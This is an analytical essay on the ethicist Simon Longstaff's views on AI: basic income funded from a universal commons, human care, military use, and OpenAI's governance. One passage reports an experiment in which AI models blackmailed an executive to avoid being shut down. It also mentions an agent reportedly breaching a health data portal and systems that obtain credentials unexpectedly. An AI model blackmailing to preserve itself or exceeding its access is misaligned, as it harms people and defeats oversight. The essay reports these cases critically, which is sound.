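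The question of who owns the machines remains. Slavery gave leisure to slave owners, and if a few companies own the machines, everyone else is in a worse position than an Athenian citizen. Many citizens also farmed or practised a trade, and Athens paid its jurors so that poorer men could afford to serve. Indigenous Australia is a better precedent in this respect, because it did not need an enslaved class. But people there could feed themselves from land they had a recognised right to use, which a redundant bank clerk in Sydney can't do. In both societies, people could live well without jobs because they had a claim on whatever produced the food.

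### The universal commons

Longstaff's answer to this is the universal commons, an idea he developed with Alan Schwartz, an Australian philanthropist. He explained it to Day One using the example of a potato farm. The farmer pays for land, wages and other costs, sells the potatoes and keeps the profit. But she also relies on clean water, clean air and a peaceful society, and pays less for them than they are worth. Longstaff suggests that a reasonable percentage of the profit should go back to society, partly to maintain those things and partly as a payment to everyone, because everyone owns them in common. The payment could amount to a universal basic income, a regular sum for every person whether or not they work.

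This argument doesn't depend on his forecast. People would be owed their share even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed, because the claim rests on ownership, not need. BIEN similarly argues that the best case for a basic income never required paid work to disappear. Its disadvantage is that a fair share may not be enough to live on.

The idea has a long history. *Common Wealth Dividends*, a study of payments funded by fees on common resources, cites Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* (1797) and the dividend that Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil money. Scientific American's *The Case for ‘Universal Property’* says the right to that dividend cannot be bought, sold or concentrated in a few hands. The dividend has usually been worth US$1,000 to US$2,000 a year, which helps but would not replace a wage.

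Schwartz's version was far more ambitious. In the speech *A better measure of value*, Schwartz (2018) credited the underlying idea to Longstaff and proposed to claim all the earth's natural and social resources, from clean water to literacy, on behalf of every living person. Everyone would hold one equal share that they could not sell. Businesses would lease what they used through an exchange and return it undamaged, and part of the fees would go to the shareholders, meaning all of humanity. In February 2019, *Universal Commons At Nesta* (Elkington, 2019) called Schwartz and Longstaff "the brains behind" the project, which was then preparing a prize for measuring such resources.

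Measurement was always going to be the hard part, because it is much harder to say how much community trust a bank used up last year than to meter the water a farm takes from a river. Disclosure Hub's blog post *Recognizing social and natural capital* (2019) doubted that the accounting could ever be as simple as promised on the project's website.

The scheme Longstaff described in 2026 avoids most of this by taking a share of profits, through tax or otherwise, instead of charging for each resource. That is easier to administer, but it makes what a company pays depend less on how much of the commons it uses. A farm that ruins a river and makes no profit would pay nothing, while a careful, profitable one would pay a lot. An AI company's use of air and water may also be small compared with its profits. Longstaff could reply that these companies also trained their models on a kind of commons,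 the text and images that millions of people made, but he didn't make that argument in the interview.

He also leaves the levy's rate open. Paying each of Australia's more than 20 million adults $20,000 a year would cost over $400 billion. If the levy took 20% of profits, businesses would need to make $2 trillion in profit a year, well over half of Australia's current GDP. Longstaff expects automation to make the country much richer, and it would have to for the levy to cover the payment, unless the payment were small or the rate very high.

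It is also unclear who would pay. He talks about companies that profit from the commons, but also says that perhaps "we all contribute". Much of the profit from AI may arise abroad. Victoria University's *The tax changes in the budget only scratch the surface* cites an estimate that the five largest technology companies took A$15 billion in revenue in Australia in a year and paid $254 million in tax. Company tax falls on profit, not revenue, so those two figures alone don't show how much tax the companies avoided, but the article explains that companies can move profits to where tax is low. They can't move a mine, so Longstaff's other example, lithium, is a more promising source of money than a chatbot. He says that Australia keeps only a few per cent of the value of the lithium it digs up, and that machines could do the dirty and dangerous processing at home.

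He imagines that people with a basic income would care for others and trade with their neighbours, one supplying eggs and another cooking. Governments find it hard to tax this kind of barter, so the more of it there was, the more the basic income payments would depend on the levy.

### The doctor who brings bad news

Longstaff thinks there will still be things only people can do, and his main example is a doctor telling a patient that she is dying. A machine may make the diagnosis, he told Day One, but only another human can put a hand on her shoulder and share her knowledge of "what it means to be mortal". He expects robots to become very convincing, but says they will simulate the touch without knowing what it means.

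One study supports Longstaff's view that people value being understood by somebody, and not only the words. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written replies and told some of the readers that a person had written them. The same replies seemed more empathic and supportive when people believed a human had written them.

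It also reveals a difficulty for Longstaff's argument. The comfort came from what people believed, so a machine that passed for human could provide it. The patient would still be comforted, but she would not know the truth about who was comforting her, which is a serious loss of a different kind. His argument works best as a reason to tell patients when they are dealing with a machine.

He extends the point to objects, saying that people pay more for artisanal bread and hand-cut chips because they like things that bear the mark of a maker. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the cheaper option always wins. If customers will pay extra for human work, some firms will make money by employing people. There may not be many such firms, since most people still buy most of their bread from a supermarket.

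Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a human advantage less profound than knowledge of death. Employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring, and fallen among young workers in those that rely on textbook knowledge. On this evidence, an employer may keep a worker because she has done the job for twenty years.

### Is a digital copy always incomplete?

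Longstaff tends to combine his argument about mortality with a second one, about the difference between digital and analogue. In 2025 he wrote that a machine can't really know what mortality means because it exists in a digital world, while humans are "wholly analogue". He argues that a digital version of something analogue may get closer and closer to the original but is never complete. In the interview he gave the example of a sine wave, a perfectly smooth curve, which he said always has jagged edges, however fine, when it is turned into bits.

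The sampling theorem, a basic result in engineering, contradicts this picture. If a sound contains no frequencies above a certain limit, and you measure the height of its wave at regular intervals, more than twice per cycle of the highest frequency, only one curve within that limit passes through all the measured points. The points therefore determine the whole wave exactly, including the parts between them. Adding together one small ripple for each measurement rebuilds the original smooth curve, without the steps that people draw in diagrams of digital sound. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 cycles per second, which is why a compact disc stores 44,100 measurements per second.

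Part of Longstaff's point still holds. A disc has to round each measurement to one of 65,536 levels, and real sounds have faint traces above any frequency limit, so a practical copy contains small errors. More levels reduce the rounding errors but never remove them. However, analogue systems also have errors, such as tape hiss and noise in nerves. Once the rounding error is far smaller than the noise in a listener's own ear, it is hard to see what the copy could leave out that matters. Humans are also not obviously "wholly analogue", since most nerve cells signal by either firing a pulse or not.

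Even if digital copies always missed something, that would not show that they missed the understanding of death. A record player is wholly analogue and understands nothing. If an engineer ran an AI system on analogue chips, Longstaff would presumably still not want it to break the news to a patient. He was more careful in 2026, when he said that what the difference amounts to is an interesting question. His argument from mortality is better without the distinction between analogue and digital, because it needs only the claim that the machine has no life of its own to lose. Longstaff asserts this, and many people would grant it for current systems.

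### The conveyor belt and the radiologist

Longstaff's workplace safety example is also about care. A camera system detects a worker's hand moving towards a dangerous conveyor belt and stops the belt. The hand is safe, but no colleague has said, "I care about you enough to tell you stop." Longstaff told Day One that people in an organisation that left safety to machines would gradually lose the habit of looking out for one another.

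Longstaff does not oppose the machine, which is reasonable because a colleague may not be looking. His claim about culture is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it. The opposite could happen if people who no longer had to watch the belt had more time to notice that someone was exhausted. A firm could also have the system stop the belt and then send a supervisor to talk to the worker.

Longstaff seems to have changed his mind about doctors. In September 2025, he said radiologists and pathologists would be among the first people made redundant by expert systems. Less than a year later, he said that the number of pathologists had not fallen, although AI could outperform many of them, and that surgeons would not disappear either. The two statements are compatible, since the redundancies could still come, but the emphasis is very different and he didn't explain the shift. His reason for keeping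 surgeons was that they can put a hand on a patient's shoulder. That is a weak defence of pathologists, who spend most of their time with tissue samples and usually leave it to another doctor to give patients bad news.

A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women gives a better idea of what might happen. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. A hospital could therefore screen the same number of women with little more than half the reading time, or the same staff could read nearly 80% more scans. Which happens depends largely on how many women are waiting to be screened and whether anyone will pay to screen them.

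## How does he judge catastrophic risk, military use and the conduct of AI companies?

Longstaff takes existential risk from AI seriously but has said very little about it. In his February 2024 essay, he wrote that we know as little about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) might look like as we do about its risks. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He wanted debate about existential risk to move at least as fast as the technology, which he admitted was "a tall order". But most of the essay is about work and taxes, and he argued that the threat of destruction should not take up all our attention. He also wanted people to discuss what sort of society they might have to create, and he could find no such discussion in politics or the media.

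By 2026 Longstaff was putting even less emphasis on the danger. He told Day One that he was an optimist and "a great supporter of AI" who wanted people to use it for support as widely as possible. He has no plans to buy a bunker. When Georgie Healy asked what kept him up at night, he named the lack of discussion about the society we want once we harness AI "to its greatest potential". He sounded less cheerful in a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, which described deep uncertainty about whether technologies like AI would be a blessing or a curse.

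He does not give a probability of catastrophe, a timeline or an account of how people might lose control of an AI system in any of these statements. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million could therefore both accept everything he has said, though they would want very different policies.

### Chatonsky and the loss of control

The Ethics Centre has also published a far more alarmed view by another writer. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) argues that the gravest danger is that humans will lose control of highly capable AI. Stéphane Chatonsky is a company director who invests in Australian AI companies and advises them, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate. He argues that an AI system could be catastrophic without being hostile if it valued something more than human wellbeing and could act directly in the world,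 just as people can build a house on an ant nest without having anything against the ants.

His main evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers gave sixteen models from the major AI companies access to the emails of a simulated firm, which included personal information about an executive who was about to shut the model down. Most of the models tried to blackmail the executive. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the experiment shows what a model may do in that situation but provides much less evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

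Dean (2026), the Centre's resident philosopher, sounds calmer in *Machine without a ghost*, writing that nobody has yet seen an AI choose its own goals. But Chatonsky's argument doesn't depend on that, because a system can do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, mentions that an OpenAI agent reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's universal healthcare system in June 2026. Nigel Shadbolt, the Oxford computer scientist Shao interviewed, worries about systems that cheat or obtain credentials in ways their developers did not expect, although existential risk is not his main focus.

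Chatonsky wants the United Nations to sponsor a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, independent of AI companies and reporting perhaps every six months. He doesn't mention that the UN General Assembly had already voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, though it gave the panel no power over developers. According to PauseAI, a campaign group, the Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute in late 2025, but the industry minister declined to commit to mandatory independent safety evaluations. Longstaff's approval process for dangerous systems would require evaluations of that kind.

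### Which should come first?

Loss of control deserves priority mainly because it could be permanent. A country that handles automation badly can raise taxes or change its government ten years later, but extinction can't be reversed. Chatonsky cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible. Even if the chance were only 1%, a tenth of his lower figure, it would justify far more work than governments now fund.

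In Longstaff's favour, AI that stays under control can also do great damage. Even if engineers made every system do exactly what its owner wants, somebody would still have to decide who the owners are, what they may do with their systems and how everyone else will live. A bad decision could become permanent if a few companies or governments gained enough power to block later reform. People who have thought about what they want from AI also have a better basis for refusing some of it. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) make a related point in *AI's existential crisis*, arguing that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risk.

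Chatonsky's priority is more convincing, because people who lose control of AI also lose the chance to decide what it is for. But Longstaff's question can be worked on at the same time, since mostly different people would do that work. Longstaff exaggerated when he wrote that the discussion could not be found anywhere, as campaigners and economists had been arguing about automation and basic incomes for years.

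Slower development would help with both problems. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a July report that recommended a verified slowdown between the US and China, so that the change would take perhaps a decade instead of one year. The extra time was meant to help deal with job losses and concentrated power as well as loss of control. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also argued for voluntary slowdowns. Pachocki said that no lab could yet align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

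Longstaff doesn't seem to have joined this debate. His essays for The Ethics Centre between September and late November 2026 covered other subjects, including cricket. His position is hard to guess, because "ought before can" is a good reason to accept a pause, but he also insists that ethics need not hold back innovation. His favourite question would be useful whether or not he supported a pause. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticises Anthropic for calling for a slowdown without a plan, and asks what the pause would be "toward".

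### Claude Mythos and the Pentagon

Longstaff gave Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an example of a system capable of extreme harm. He described it to Day One as a potential weapon that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in any system. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never intended. The same model that helps a hospital find and repair a flaw in its patient records system could help an attacker exploit that flaw to shut the hospital down.

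Anthropic had been working with the Pentagon, but they disagreed when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Longstaff thought Anthropic was right not to give the Pentagon a "blank check". He argued that Mythos had unlimited uses, so whoever held it could attack anything, including civilian infrastructure. He also seriously doubted that the Pentagon obeyed the law, citing American attacks on boats in the Caribbean that killed people clinging to wreckage and that some have argued broke the laws of war.

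He allowed that other suppliers might reasonably accept the government's terms if their tools were weaker. In his view, the more harm a tool can do, the more its supplier needs to know about the buyer. This is sensible, and it explains why he wasn't satisfied when Healy put to him the Pentagon's argument that domestic surveillance was fine because it was legal. Longstaff has always held that a law can be unjust.

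However, Longstaff's explanation of the dispute doesn't fit what Anthropic asked for. A soldier who used Mythos to disable a foreign hospital would break neither of the company's two conditions, because a human would have chosen the target and nobody would be spying on Americans. He has given a good reason to restrict Mythos, but it was probably not Anthropic's main reason for refusing, since the company's conditions would still have allowed this kind of hacking.

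The government has a reasonable argument too. Commanders can't safely plan an operation around a tool if its maker might change how it behaves. There is also a democratic objection, that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. This ought to trouble Longstaff, who puts so much weight on ministers answering to parliament. He could reply that Anthropic was only declining to help the government, not stopping it from acting, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

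The government went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Longstaff addressed only whether Anthropic was right to refuse, which neither ruling settles.

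He is not quite a neutral observer. He told Healy that he had been enjoying Claude and that the Pentagon affair had influenced his choice.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Longstaff has said less about autonomous weapons than his views on Anthropic might suggest. In June 2024 he listed lethal autonomous weapons as an open question. The same month, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged Australia to act against "killer robots", weapons that would select and attack targets using sensor data. It distinguished them from the attack drones that armies have used since 2020 in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, which circle in search of a target but still have human operators. Human control does not guarantee restraint, however, and Human Rights Watch also describes three drone strikes by Burkina Faso's military that killed at least 60 civilians at two markets and a funeral.

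In a talk on military AI at the Centre's Festival of Dangerous Ideas, the media scholar Michael Richardson argued that the technology can make violence worse by distancing decision-makers from suffering and deferring responsibility. Longstaff's necessary fiction seems to address the second problem, since the commander who deployed the weapon would have to answer for what it did. But she couldn't be convicted of a war crime on that basis, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. This is a strong argument for keeping a human in charge of each decision to kill, and Longstaff could make it from principles he already holds.

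### OpenAI and its donors

Healy also asked Longstaff about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was in court when they spoke. She said Musk gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a non-profit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then made it for-profit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) confirms the sum. Her account of the change to for-profit is too simple, because the non-profit still exists and, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, owns about a quarter of the for-profit company. Musk's lawyer compared this arrangement to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

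Longstaff said that by accepting money for a charitable purpose, Altman and his colleagues made "a kind of covenant" with the donors, which created a presumption in favour of preserving the charity. But the charity existed to develop AI, and he suspected they found that this would take billions of dollars, which investors would provide only if OpenAI became commercial. He saw this as a choice between two good things, the project and the promise to pursue it as a charity. Since "ought implies can", Altman might argue that he had no duty to keep OpenAI a charity if a charity could not carry out the project.

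Longstaff didn't think this fully excused Altman. In his view, Altman should have told the donors the truth and asked them to consent to the change or take their money back for another charitable cause. Altman should also have promised strict limits to keep the original purpose ahead of profit. Longstaff admitted that he didn't know whether any of this had happened, but he thought Musk would not have sued if it had.

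The appeal to impossibility is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could have stayed a charity and done cheaper work, such as safety research. Perhaps it couldn't have stayed a charity and also built the most advanced AI. But when a person can keep either of two commitments but not both, "ought implies can" means only that she isn't obliged to keep both. It doesn't determine which one she should break. Longstaff's presumption in favour of the charity suggests that OpenAI should have given up its ambition to build the most advanced AI, unless the donors agreed otherwise.

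Refunds would not have solved everything either, because OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and most of humanity never donated. Even if every donor had taken their money back, the public would still have lost a charity that controlled an extremely valuable technology. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) notes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules that govern non-profits.

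Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, but only because he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours after three weeks of testimony and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit purpose. The jury's role was advisory, and the judge accepted its verdict. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) explains that Musk sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution. Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and says that Musk planned to appeal. OpenAI's founders maintained that he had known of their plans all along, according to PBS (2026). Even if he did, Longstaff's test requires consent, and a donor can know about a plan without agreeing to it.

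Longstaff is generally wary of what AI companies say about themselves. He told Day One that a company's claim to put safety first would mean something if it were true, but he suspects that many companies make it glibly. He was more impressed by Microsoft and Anthropic's work on having two AI systems check each other, which he said removes much of the risk that a model will make things up. The size of the benefit depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one question in 400. But two models that learned from the same false web page may well make the same error, and the check would then miss it.

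### Faked voices at election time

Longstaff's concern about deception extends to elections. In *Lies corrupt democracy*, Longstaff (2025) starts from the premise that a government's authority depends on the consent of the governed, and that people can't give informed consent on the basis of lies. Lying in politics is ancient, but a lie can now reach a huge audience at once. A voter may be unable to tell a manipulated video from a real one, and someone can clone a voice from a thirty-second clip. He also notes that exposing more of this interference makes people trust everything less, including what is true.

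His remedy relies on people more than technology. He wants politicians who don't lie, regulators with more power to identify and punish those who do, and journalists who put truth ahead of commercial interest. He compares journalists to auditors, who check company accounts so that investors can make informed decisions. The comparison is helpful because journalists can check things ordinary voters can't, for example by phoning the people who were in the room when a politician supposedly made a remark. They can also vouch for a genuine recording that a politician dismisses as fake.

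But the law gives auditors access to a company's books and makes companies hire them, while a journalist must usually rely on what people choose to reveal. Nobody has to read what the journalist publishes, either. A careful newspaper does little for a voter who already distrusts it, or for anyone who hears a cloned voice the night before the poll. Longstaff also wants the public to distinguish real journalists from impostors. This would be risky if the government decided who counted as a real journalist, and he acknowledges that Australia has good reason to be cautious about restricting speech.

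Oddly, he asks nothing in the essay of the companies that make the cloning tools. By the argument he made to Day One a year later, they would share responsibility for any foreseeable misuse they could have prevented. Finlay (2025), a colleague at the Centre, comes closer to holding the toolmakers responsible in *That's not me*, an essay on pornographic deepfakes, which make up the vast majority of deepfakes posted online. Finlay reports the view of advocates such as Grace Tame that governments should outlaw the tools themselves, although he puts most of his own hope in education.

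### The Australian Institute of Applied Ethics

Longstaff's most concrete plan for the public discussion he wants is a new national institute. The Ethics Centre's *Open letter to Treasurer makes economic case for ethics* (2024) asked the Australian government for a single payment of $33.3 million to establish an Australian Institute of Applied Ethics, which the Centre proposed jointly with the University of New South Wales and the University of Sydney. The national bodies for welfare groups, trade unions and big business supported it, as did politicians including senators David Pocock and Jacqui Lambie. Sophie Scamps, an independent member of parliament, said it would educate leaders in ethical decision-making and involve citizens in decisions about issues such as AI. Eleven days after the letter, Longstaff ended his essay on AI and existential risk by asking readers to support the institute.

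The letter promised a return of $45 billion a year, or more than $1,300 for every dollar spent. The $45 billion figure comes from Deloitte Access Economics' estimate of what Australia would gain if its ethical standards improved by 10%. The estimate doesn't show that an institute of this size could achieve that improvement, and prosperity may increase trust as well as result from it. But the proposal could be worthwhile even with a much smaller return, since a thousandth of that gain would add $45 million a year to the economy and repay the institute's cost within the first year.

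The government appears not to have funded it. In a 2026 essay supporting Helen Haines, another independent politician, Longstaff was still lamenting Australia's failure to invest "even a fraction of our resources" in what he calls ethical infrastructure.
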